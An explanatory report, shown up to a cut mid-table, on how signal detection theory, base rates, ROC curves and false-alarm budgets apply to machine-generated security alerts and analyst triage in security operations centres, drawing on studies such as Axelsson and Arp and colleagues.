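# Signal detection theory and AI-generated security alerts: how hits, misses and false alarms shape operators' trust

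## The four possible outcomes of a security alert

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how an observer decides whether something is present when the evidence is noisy. The observer can be a person listening for a faint tone or a program working through login records. In computer security, the thing to detect is an attack. Software, much of it now built on machine learning, monitors logins, network traffic or the doors of a building and raises an alert when an event looks suspicious enough. A person then decides what to do about it. Many organisations have a team for this work, called the security operations centre (SOC). Its first decision on each alert, whether to close it or pass it on for investigation, is called triage. Signal detection theory provides a way to count the mistakes of both the software and the team, with missed attacks counted separately from false alarms.

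Signal detection theory grew out of radar and psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, addressed the engineering problem of an observer who receives a voltage that varies over a fixed interval and must decide whether its source is noise or a signal plus noise. In the same year Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied the approach to people looking for a light signal against a uniform background. Acoustics Today (2021) places the theory's origin in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan and gives the standard example of a radar operator judging whether a blip on a noisy screen is an aircraft. Earlier psychophysicists had scored people mainly on how often they detected a signal that was there, with rough corrections for false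 reports. Detection rate alone is a poor score, since anyone who says "yes" every time gets full marks. David Green and John Swets set out the theory in their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which papers on automation still cite. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, extended it to people who work with alarms, modelling the operator and the alarm together in cockpits, power-plant control rooms and automated factories.

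### One login, from event to decision

When one account logs in from Seattle and Moscow within an hour and 45 minutes, security teams call the pattern "impossible travel" because nobody can fly that fast. Roden and Layman (2020) use this example in *Cry Wolf*. They built 73 practice alerts from real ones from their university's detection systems, adding some random noise to the values.

Deployed detectors do more than compare the time between the logins with the flight time. *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel*, by a Microsoft employee who posts as assafyatziv (2022), describes the company's version. The software groups a user's activity into visits, one per country and session. It leaves out visits from addresses that belong to a cloud provider or to a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes traffic through a computer somewhere else, because such an address doesn't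 show where the user is. If the two remaining visits are similar enough, the software raises no alert. Otherwise it classifies each visit as normal or suspicious, using the user's past habits and signals from the login service, such as whether the user passed a second identity check, and raises an alert if at least one visit is suspicious. Signal detection theory ignores these details and treats the detector as something that gives each event a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

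Microsoft credits these and other changes with cutting false positives by almost 75%. The post gives no matching figure for attacks that the filters now hide. There must be some, because the filters exclude connections through known VPNs from the comparison, including those made by intruders.

An analyst then reviews the alert. For the Seattle and Moscow pair, the record lists four successful logins and one failure from Seattle, eleven successes and three failures from Moscow, ordinary telecom providers in both cities, and a 0% likelihood that the user was on a VPN. Roden and Layman's guidance for analysts treats a telecom provider as a sign that somebody is physically there, so two people seem to be using one account, and the analyst should escalate the alert. Another alert in the set should be closed, although its timing looks at least as suspicious, with logins from Miami and London only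 54 minutes apart. The Miami login came over a mobile network, and a phone abroad may route through its home country first, so its owner is in London.

Roden and Layman could say which answer was right because they wrote the answer key. A working analyst has no key. The user may confirm the trip by phone, an investigator may find the intruder's traces weeks later, or nobody may ever find out. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), which used these alerts, gave its 52 participants no feedback on their decisions during the main task, on the grounds that real analysts get none either. Missed attacks are the hardest to learn about because there is no alert to go back to.

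### The table of outcomes

Cross the truth with the detector's output and there are four possibilities.

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack present** | **Hit** (true positive): a thief in Moscow has the password, and an alert appears | **Miss** (false negative): the thief connects through a VPN, and no alert appears |
| **No attack present** | **False alarm** (false positive): a traveller's phone connects through its home network, and an alert appears | **Correct rejection** (true negative): the owner logs in from home and later from the office, and no alert appears |

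Every event must fit into exactly one of the table's two rows. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, identify this division into two non-overlapping states as a basis of the standard theory. Some security events don't fit this division neatly. For example, a rule may match correctly but the cause turns out to be legitimate activity, which analysts call a benign trigger.

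### Four rates from one set of counts

Published counts for all four outcomes are easier to find outside security. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists checked 100 filled medicine bottles with the help of an imperfect AI system that recommended accepting or rejecting each one. A wrongly filled bottle was the equivalent of an attack. The researchers fixed the system's record in advance at 22 hits, 2 misses, 16 false alarms and 60 correct rejections. A login detector with the same record on 100 pairs of logins would catch 22 of 24 attacks and raise 16 false alarms.

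| Measure | Question it answers | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | What share of attacks trigger an alert? | 22 / (22 + 2) | 92% |
| False-alarm rate | What share of harmless events trigger an alert? | 16 / (16 + 60) | 21% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | What share of alerts are true? | 22 / (22 + 16) | 58% |
| Negative predictive value | In what share of silent cases is there really no attack? | 60 / (60 + 2) | 97% |

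The hit rate and the false-alarm rate each describe one row of the table of outcomes. The hit rate is the share of real threats that the detector flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flagged. These two rates are enough to fill in both rows, because the miss rate is 100% minus the hit rate (8%) and the correct-rejection rate is 100% minus the false-alarm rate (79%).

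Precision and negative predictive value are calculated down the columns. They are closer to the operator's position, because an operator can see whether there is an alert but not whether an attack is under way. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* defines positive predictive value, another name for precision, as the probability of a signal given a red cue, and negative predictive value as the probability of no signal given a green cue. Both depend on the detector and on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are attacks. The base rate in this example is 24%, far higher than any working network would have.

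Accuracy is a worse summary than any of the four outcomes. The detector was right 82 times out of 100, but a detector that never raised an alert would have been right 76 times.

### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

In the same example, the false alarm rate is 21% by the table's definition, which divides false alarms by all harmless events. Many security papers divide them by all alerts instead, which gives 16 out of 38, or 42%.

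*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* uses the second definition, "the ratio of false alarms to all alarms". Its "86%" group saw 43 false alarms among 50 alerts. The other quantity can't be calculated from that experiment, because participants saw only alerts and there were no silent cases to count. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is a much-cited analysis of intrusion detection systems, software that watches computers and networks for signs of attack. It formally defines the false alarm rate as the probability of an alert when there is no intrusion, but about a page later it refers to "a 50% false alarm rate of a total 100 alarms", which can only mean a share of the alerts.

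"False alarm rate" can mean the share of alerts that are false or the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, and confusing the two can seriously mislead readers about the technology. Roden and Layman write that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%, meaning that more than 95 in 100 alerts are false. A system that flagged that share of harmless events would be useless. But if attacks are rare enough, more than 95% of a detector's alerts can be false even when it flags only a tiny share of harmless events.

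In this report, the **false-alarm rate** is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert, and the **false-alarm share** is the share of alerts that are false, which is one minus precision. "Sensitivity" also has two meanings. In the experiment on false alarms, it means the hit rate, as it does in medical research. In signal detection theory, it usually means d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how far apart a detector's scores for attacks and for harmless events are.

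### The machine and the person in series

The table so far describes only the software, but the analyst is also a detector, since she judges evidence and can make either kind of error. Parasuraman and colleagues say one advantage of the theory is that it can score a human, a machine or the two together on a common scale. Escalating a true alert is a hit for the analyst, and closing one is a miss. Escalating a false alert is a false alarm, and closing one is a correct rejection.

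Suppose the login detector passes its 38 alerts to an analyst, who escalates 20 of the 22 true alerts and 4 of the 16 false ones. The analyst's numbers are invented to show how the two tables are related.

| Event | Detector | Analyst | Cases | Outcome for the detector | Outcome for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Alert | Escalates | 20 | Hit | Hit |
| Attack | Alert | Closes | 2 | Hit | Miss |
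| Attack | Silent | Sees nothing | 2 | Miss | Miss |
| Harmless | Alert | Escalates | 4 | False alarm | False alarm |
| Harmless | Alert | Closes | 12 | False alarm | Correct rejection |
| Harmless | Silent | Sees nothing | 60 | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |

The pair's hit rate is the detector's hit rate times the analyst's hit rate on the alerts she receives: 22/24 × 20/22 = 20/24, or 83%. Their false-alarm rates multiply in the same way: 16/76 × 4/16 = 4/76, or about 5%. Adding the analyst raised precision from 58% to 83%, but she dismissed two attacks that the software had caught. As long as she sees only alerts, the pair can never catch more attacks than the detector does alone.

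The detector's precision is also the analyst's base rate. Of the 38 cases on her screen, 22 are attacks, so attacks make up 58% of what she sees, although they are 24% of all events. Experimenters change this base rate when they vary the share of false alarms among the alerts that participants judge.

The multiplication makes the two detectors look more independent than they are. Sorkin and Woods modelled the human and the machine as monitoring "partially correlated noisy channels", meaning that the evidence each receives overlaps. If the software misses a stolen session because the thief has copied the victim's browser settings, the analyst may well miss it for the same reason. The calculation therefore has to use the analyst's hit rate on attacks that triggered an alert, not her hit rate on attacks in general. Sorkin and Woods also found that overall performance depends heavily on how the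 alarm's threshold interacts with the way the person monitors. Designers usually pick the threshold that gives the machine its best results, but in the model that threshold is not the best one for the human and machine together. A SOC therefore cannot predict how well its analysts will do with a detector from a vendor's test of the detector alone.

### Compliance, reliance, trust and suspicion

**Compliance** is acting as if there is an attack when the detector raises an alert. **Reliance** is acting as if there is no attack when it raises none. The analyst in the example complied with 24 of 38 alerts, or 63%, and relied on the detector completely in the 62 cases without an alert, since she investigated none of them. Neither figure measures whether her decisions were correct. Reliance is a choice only when the operator can check for attacks without an alert, as a guard can check the camera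 feed while the motion alarm is quiet.

The distinction between compliance and reliance goes back to Joachim Meyer. His *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment in which students watched a display with the help of a warning light, suggested that the two might be dimensions of users' trust. His later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, treated them as two forms of response, and most writers since have followed that usage. Some papers swap the terms. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) uses "reliance" for agreeing with an alarm and "compliance" for agreeing with its absence.

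**Trust** is the operator's expectation that the system will serve its purpose. It is a state of mind, so researchers mostly measure it by asking operators. Kim and colleagues had their pharmacists mark a line between "Not at all trust" and "Completely trust" after every bottle. Such ratings are at best loosely linked to behaviour. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies in which people reported high trust in an automated system but chose to do the job by hand, and others in which people with low trust relied on a poor system anyway, particularly when they were busy. They argue for studying compliance and reliance directly, as observable behaviours that imply no particular mental cause. That seems right for predicting what operators will do, but a manager who wants to change their behaviour will probably also need to know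 why they do it.

Trust is a state of mind about the detector, whereas **suspicion** is a state of uncertainty in which the operator considers that someone may be acting with malicious intent. An analyst can escalate the Seattle and Moscow alert because the rulebook requires it, without feeling suspicious, or can become suspicious of a colleague's odd login without any alert. One participant in the false-alarm experiment reported that only a few alerts seemed definitely to deserve escalation, but that they had escalated many more to avoid missing a threat. A log of that person's clicks would show high compliance, but not how many of those alerts the person believed.

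## How the threshold and the rarity of attacks determine the errors

Analysts who escalate doubtful alerts for fear of missing an attack have lowered their threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they act. A detector has a threshold too, and whoever runs it can usually change it. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse. The number of false alarms for each additional attack caught depends on how well the detector separates attacks from harmless events and on how rare attacks are. On most networks, attacks are so rare that most alerts are false alarms, even with a very good detector.

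### Two overlapping sets of scores

Suppose a detector scores every event for how suspicious it looks. Most harmless events score low, but a traveller on a foreign phone network scores higher than a colleague at her desk. Most attacks score high, but an intruder who logs in from the victim's own city may not. A graph of how often each score occurs, with separate curves for harmless events and attacks, therefore shows two overlapping humps. The threshold is a vertical line through both. The hit rate is the share of the attack hump to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless hump to the right. Moving the line raises or lowers both rates together.

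The standard version of the theory assumes that both humps are normal curves with the same spread. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.90) is 1.28, because 90% of the area under the curve lies to the left of the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

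On a network with a million events a day, of which 20 are attacks, a detector with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 catches 18 attacks, misses 2 and raises about 1,000 false alarms (0.001 × 999,980). Its d′ is high, at 1.28 − (−3.09), or about 4.4. By comparison, the AI system that checked medicine bottles for pharmacists in Kim and colleagues' study had a d′ of about 2.2. The detector's false-alarm rate is also low by the standards of *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), which put the rates of most machine-learning intrusion detectors at around 1 in 100, with a rare exception at 1 in 1,000. Yet only 18 of this detector's 1,018 alerts are true, a precision of about 1.8%.

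Its owner can improve the precision by raising the threshold. The table shows the same detector, with the same d′, at four settings.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless score | False alarms a day | Hits | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.19 | 14,400 | 19.7 | 0.3 | 0.14% |
| 3.09 | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 1.8% |
| 4.13 | 18 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 40% |
| 4.66 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 83% |

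Raising the threshold to cut false alarms from 1,000 to 18 also reduces hits from 18 to 12. Many teams would accept that trade-off, but it still leaves eight attacks a day without an alert. Reducing both misses and false alarms requires a higher d′, which usually means giving the detector better evidence, such as whether the user passed a second identity check.

### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the detector never raises an alert, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. A detector that guesses at random lies on the diagonal between these points. Axelsson illustrates how a lax rule causes false alarms with one that calls anything with a large red nose a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer. Changing the threshold moves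 a detector along its curve, while a higher d′ moves the curve towards the top left.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event. The detector in the example has an area of 0.999, yet 98% of its alerts at the original threshold are false. The area is correct but nearly useless here, because the range from zero to 1,000 false alarms a day takes up only the first thousandth of the horizontal axis. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends plotting precision against recall (the hit rate) when attacks are this rare.

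The area under the ROC curve can also rank detectors in the wrong order. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) retested VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. VulDeePecker had a slightly larger area than a set of standard models (0.984 versus 0.982), but at a false-alarm rate of 2.9% it found 82% of the vulnerable snippets, while the standard models found 89%. A simple linear classifier with an area of 0.986 found 96%.

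A ROC curve from a real test is a staircase because a finite set of scores allows only a finite number of thresholds. Plotting software tends to join the corners with sloping lines. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a comparison of detectors for industrial plants, warns that a point read from one of these lines describes performance that no single threshold produces. The steps are widest at very low false-alarm rates, where a security team most needs an accurate reading. Axelsson points out that a detector could reach the points on these lines by switching at random between two thresholds, but he uses this hypothetical detector only as a sanity check and does not recommend building it.

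### Axelsson's base-rate argument

The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to overlook the base rate when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson introduces it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive outnumber the sick by about 100 to one.

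Bayes' rule gives the same calculation for alerts. With p for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The top line is the share of all events that are attacks with an alert, and the bottom line adds the harmless events with an alert. It is easier to see what is going on in the form of odds:

true alerts / false alerts = [p / (1 − p)] × [H / F]

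In the example there is one attack for every 49,999 harmless events. An alert multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.90/0.001, or 900. This is strong evidence by ordinary standards, but there are still only 18 true alerts for every 1,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be true, the multiplier would have to be about 50,000. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 50,000, or 20 false alarms a day.

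The base rate in the example comes from Axelsson, who imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and one security officer who probably had other duties. The site's computers wrote a million audit records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day. He also assumed that each would produce about ten records, based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs, so 20 records in a million would come from intrusions.

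| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Axelsson's figure for precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Losing 30% of the hits lowers precision by eight percentage points, while a hundredfold increase in the false-alarm rate eliminates nearly all of it. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector's performance. He wanted at least half of all alerts to be true, a figure he had to assume because nobody had yet run the experiment with security staff. Studies of industrial plants suggested to him that most operators would already have lost faith in a detector if only half its alerts were true.

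His false-alarm counts are a tenth of those in the million-event example because he treats each group of ten records as one event. The detector therefore makes 100,000 decisions a day, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms. Precision is the same in both examples because it depends on the ratio of attacks to harmless events, but the workload depends on how often the detector decides. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* describes a plant monitor that decides once every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor raises about three false alarms a day.

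Axelsson then compared his requirement, a hit rate of 0.7 with one false alarm per 100,000 events, with published test results. Anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual, had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that look for known patterns of attack came close to meeting the requirement, though he left open whether they would do as well outside the tests.

Because attacks are so rare, events that raise no alert are almost always benign. The negative predictive value in the example is 99.9998%, but the detector contributes little to this figure, because one that never raised an alert would reach 99.998%.

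### The threshold that minimises cost

Signal detection theory also has a rule for choosing the threshold. Consider one event with a particular score. If it is an attack, an alert secures the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is harmless, an alert incurs the cost of a false alarm and gives up the value of a correct rejection. Raising the alert pays when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. Rearranging that condition gives a cut-off for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among attacks than among harmless events. The detector should raise an alert when the ratio exceeds β:

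β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

The left-hand factor is the odds against an attack, 49,999 to one in the example. If correct decisions had no value and the two errors were equally harmful, β would be 49,999. The detector would then raise an alert only for scores at least about 50,000 times more common among attacks than among harmless events. This corresponds to the table's strictest setting, with 1.6 false alarms and 12 misses a day. That setting minimises the number of errors, but it is absurd for security, where a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary look at a log.

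Suppose instead that a miss costs 50,000 times as much as a false alarm. This ratio is reasonable. If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm and her time costs $60 an hour, a miss would cost $250,000, well below the average of $3.92 million that Erbacher cites for a successful attack. The higher cost of a miss now offsets the rarity of attacks, so β is about 1 and the best threshold is midway between the humps, at 2.19. At that threshold, the detector catches nearly every attack and raises about 14,000 false alarms a day.

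By the rule's own measure, this threshold is clearly the right one. If one false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the day's errors total about 29,000 units at this threshold, 101,000 at the original one and 405,000 at the threshold with 18 false alarms. But only about one alert in 730 is true at this threshold.

### A daily budget of false alarms

The cost rule gives the fourteen-thousandth false alarm the same small weight as the first, and it counts every hit as an attack dealt with. Both assumptions hold only if someone investigates every alert properly. Erbacher takes a pace of 12 alerts an hour per analyst from earlier research. At that pace, 14,400 alerts a day require 1,200 hours of work, or 150 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

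Suppose the team has time for only 100 alerts a day, roughly one analyst's shift, and the analyst opens them in no particular order. With the "best" threshold, she finds about one attack a week, and the other attacks the detector flagged are missed because she never opens their alerts. With the original threshold, she finds nearly two a day. With a threshold that produces only 100 alerts, about 85 false and 15 true, she finds 15 a day. The detector gives up five attacks at this threshold, yet the team catches far more. Once the analyst's time is full, an extra false alarm takes the place of another alert, which may be a true one, instead of adding five minutes of work.

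She would find the same 15 if she kept the low threshold and opened the highest scores first, provided she had all the day's scores before choosing. But alerts arrive through the day, and an attack at four in the afternoon may come after she has used up her hundred checks. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate intrusion detectors, therefore treats ranking after the fact and alerting in time order as answers to different questions.

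The practical alternative to the cost rule is to limit false alarms. The team decides how many it can handle a day, sets the threshold to produce that number, and compares detectors by their hits. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson criterion. The team doesn't have to put a value on a miss or estimate the base rate. It only has to know the number of harmless events, which is nearly the total number of events when attacks are rare.

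In 1998 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored a competition between intrusion detectors. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, believe that it produced the field's first ROC curves. They note that the organisers counted false alarms per day to show how much of analysts' time the alarms would take. The organisers considered a system with hundreds of false alarms a day almost unusable, however many attacks it detected. Haines, Kendall and colleagues ran the evaluation at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types against a simulated government network. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of the attacks that had also appeared in the training data.

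Iannacone and Bridges observe that most later researchers went back to reporting false alarms as a share of harmless events. On any one network this share is proportional to the number of false alarms per day, but a reader who doesn't know the daily volume of events can't tell whether 0.1% means three false alarms a day or a thousand.

Some recent work has returned to budgets of various kinds. *Facade* (2024), which describes a detector of insider threats, assumes that analysts audit a fixed share of events, starting with the highest scores. Because attacks are rare, that share is almost the same as the false-alarm rate. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of software that finds vulnerabilities, recommends reporting the hit rate at a range of stated false-alarm rates. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* set its budget before any results were seen, so the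 budget could not be chosen to make a favoured method look better.

A budget still contains an implicit judgement about costs. The threshold with 18 false alarms a day would satisfy the cost rule only if a miss cost about ten times as much as a false alarm, and I doubt any security team believes that. The team has really decided how many analysts to employ. A manager can put a price on going from 30 alerts a day to 100, which takes about six more hours of work and catches nearly three more of the 20 attacks.

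A detector may also exceed its false-alarm budget even when the threshold is set in advance. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), researchers set thresholds on three test environments to allow ten false alarms a day, then applied them unchanged to seven others. The detectors exceeded that limit slightly on average and by more on some days. Ten false alarms may also require fewer than ten investigations, because an analyst can settle several alerts about one account together. The researchers therefore grouped alerts into one dossier per entity per day.

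### Where the model is weak

Real scores need not follow a normal curve, and because false alarms come from the curve's extreme tail, a small departure has a large effect on their number. If the harmless scores in the example were spread 10% wider than assumed, the threshold meant to allow 18 false alarms a day would produce about 86. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, an earlier version of his paper, Axelsson (1999) wrote that choosing the best threshold requires knowing how the measurements are distributed both in normal operation and under attack. He listed this among the problems for future work.

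A tester can count false alarms directly instead of using the curve, but estimating a rate of 18 in a million to within about 10% requires around 100 false alarms, and so more than five million correctly labelled harmless events. If a smaller test of 100,000 harmless events produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 30 a day on the million-event network. These figures assume that events are independent, but a faulty update can trigger hundreds of false alarms in an hour. Arp and colleagues add that a threshold chosen on test data may be hard to reproduce in practice because real traffic is so varied.

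Attack scores don't form a single bell curve either. According to *Facade*, many of the low-scoring events in its simulated attacks were common, innocuous actions. A threshold low enough to catch them would produce too many false alarms. Missing them matters less if the detector catches another event in the same attack, because one detected event can start an investigation that uncovers the rest. If the example's 20 attacks were two intrusions of ten events each, as at Axelsson's site, a detector with a hit rate of 0.6 would miss all ten events of an intrusion about 0.01% of the time, provided that the events' scores were independent. They won't be, since an intruder who looks ordinary in one record probably looks ordinary in the next. The true figure lies somewhere between 0.01% and 40%, a range too wide to guide the choice of threshold.

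Unlike the noise in a radar signal, attackers can adapt to a detector, and Arp and colleagues recommend testing against an adversary who knows the system and searches for its weaknesses. If attackers learn to lower their scores by one standard deviation, hits fall from 18 to 12 at the original threshold, and from 12 to between four and five at the threshold with 18 false alarms. The number of false alarms doesn't change, so at the original threshold the analyst still sees about 1,000 alerts a day and has little reason to notice the drop in hits. Similarly, Axelsson notes that detection rates in the DARPA evaluation fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors.

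The base rate is also guesswork. Axelsson called his own figures subjective, and a security team's count of attacks leaves out the ones it missed. If the example's network had two attacks a day instead of 20, precision at the original threshold would fall from 1.8% to about 0.18%, and the β that minimises cost would rise tenfold. The hit rate within a fixed budget would stay the same, which is a good reason to report it.

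### How often researchers overlook the base rate

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning from the four leading security conferences and found the base-rate fallacy clearly present in three of them (10%). This figure is probably low, because the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt and counted unsuitable performance measures separately. They found that related fault clearly present in 33% of the papers and at least partly present in more than half. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security papers.

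Public test data make the mistake easy. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (2024) examined twelve public datasets and found only two in which the larger class, attacks or harmless events, made up 99% or more. Erbacher mentions a test set that was 40% attacks. The detector from the million-event example would have a precision of 99.8% on that set and 90% on one with 1% attacks, but its precision on the network is 1.8%. These figures differ only because the base rate does, so a precision figure means little without the base rate.

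Averages that include the harmless events can hide a high share of false alarms, even when the test data are unbalanced. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) studied detectors of software that secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. On one dataset, several models scored about 0.97 on weighted F1, which combines precision and hit rate for each class, then averages the results weighted by class size. Their F1 for attacks alone was 0.59. Their precision for attacks was 0.43, so 57% of the events they flagged were harmless.

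Researchers who study industrial control systems have the same habits. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of that field, found that they still report accuracy on badly unbalanced data and that few report false alarms per unit of time. Some also appear to have chosen their thresholds using the test data, which makes those thresholds look better than they would in use.

Erbacher found that researchers don't agree on what they are measuring. Besides the two meanings of "false alarm rate" already described, he found papers that used the term for the share of attacks missed. Another paper compared other papers' detection rates, although each had calculated them differently. He also objects that nobody has validated a common defence of high false-alarm counts, that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance. He wants researchers to examine false alarms as closely as they examine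 hits, to find out what they consist of and how easily an analyst could clear them.

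## What counts as a false alarm in practice

Erbacher wanted to know what false alarms consist of, and a few studies of working security teams give a partial answer. Many unwanted alerts are benign triggers, and others come from real attacks that failed. The table of outcomes has no separate row for either kind, so someone has to decide how to classify them, and that choice can change a detector's precision severalfold.

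### Four kinds of alert

| Kind of alert | Example | Did the rule find what it was written to find? | Was there an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security event | Software mistakes a computer's routine check that it is online for something suspicious | No | No |
| Benign trigger | The organisation's own scanner probes the network for weak points, on schedule | Yes | No |
| Failed attack | An outsider guesses passwords until the network blocks the address | Yes | Yes, without success |
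| Successful attack | An intruder who has taken over a database server uses it to scan other networks | Yes | Yes, with success |

The online check and the scheduled scan are two of six cases taken from a European SOC in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). The password guessing and the database server come from a research network studied in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

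If a false alarm is an alert with no attack behind it, the online check and the scheduled scan are both false alarms, and both kinds of attack are hits. Security teams often define false alarms differently. Some don't count the scan as one, because the rule worked. Others count an alert as true only if the attack succeeded, because a blocked password guess needs no further work.

The label can also depend on what the person applying it knows. The scheduled scan produced 15 alerts and 2,034 logged events in four hours. Moosmann and colleagues label these alerts trivial false positives for an analyst with the right context, such as an asset database that identifies the source as the organisation's scanner. For an analyst without that context, they label the same alerts "relevant".

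*Fuzzy signal detection theory*, by Parasuraman and colleagues, lets an event count as a signal to a degree between 0 and 1. This helps with borderline cases, but the four kinds of alert don't lie on a single scale. Scoring both a failed break-in and a scheduled scan at 0.5 would hide that the first calls for blocking an address and the second for updating a list of approved scanners.

Analysts mix the categories too. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a paper on judging the quality of SOC reports, includes criticism of a report that dismissed an alert as a false positive. The report claimed that the affected product was not in use and that the traffic was for business purposes. Business traffic would mean there was no attack, but if the product was merely not in use, the alert could still have been a real attack that had no target. The critic complained that the report gave too little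 evidence for either claim.

### Where "99% false positives" comes from

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, four were neutral and two disagreed. The survey statement defined a false positive as detecting a security event "when there was not actually a security event". Read strictly, this definition leaves out many benign triggers.

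The interviewees used the term more loosely. One engineer said that what counts as a false positive depends on how you perceive it, since customers call any alert about activity they already know of a false positive. An incident responder preferred "benign trigger" for alerts whose condition is "perfectly matched" in legitimate circumstances. A SOC manager gave the example of rules that detect outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. The alerts are always correct, but so many companies run old Java that they flood in. Another team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Neither the team nor the networking staff at the next desks knew about the tool.

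The 99% in the title comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst who said "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This is the analyst's impression of one SOC, and no published count supports it. Ten survey respondents estimated how many of the alerts they handled were legitimate, and the paper gives two of their answers. One said 1 alert in 100 was an actual threat, and the other said 50 in 200 were legitimate. If both respondents meant the same thing by a legitimate alert, their answers imply false-alarm shares of 99% and 75%.

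Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most supposed false positives are benign triggers. This is plausible, but they offer little evidence for it. The clearest support they quote is from an incident responder, who said "from hands-on experience" that benign triggers are usually very common.

Some alerts are hard to classify even with careful definitions. One interviewee's customer sells a product called a "drop table", apparently a piece of furniture with a folding side. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale sets off a rule for SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters malicious database commands through a website. The alert fits the responder's description of a benign trigger, because the text matched the rule and the circumstances were legitimate. But it also fits the definition of a plain false alarm, because no security event took place. Which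 label applies depends on whether the rule is meant to detect the phrase itself or an actual attack.

Alahmadi and colleagues want vendors and researchers to report false alarms and benign triggers separately. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better rules would stop the furniture alerts, but the Java rules already work, and only the organisation can decide whether to replace its old software or ignore the warnings.

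### A count from one network

Yang and colleagues used records to count what interviewees could only estimate. They worked with the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose network serves more than 17,000 users. The data included 115.6 million alerts from a network monitoring tool between 2018 and 2022, and 227 reports on successful attacks over two decades. Eleven of those attacks happened during the period covered by the alerts. The researchers sorted only the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

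| Cause | Alerts | Share | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
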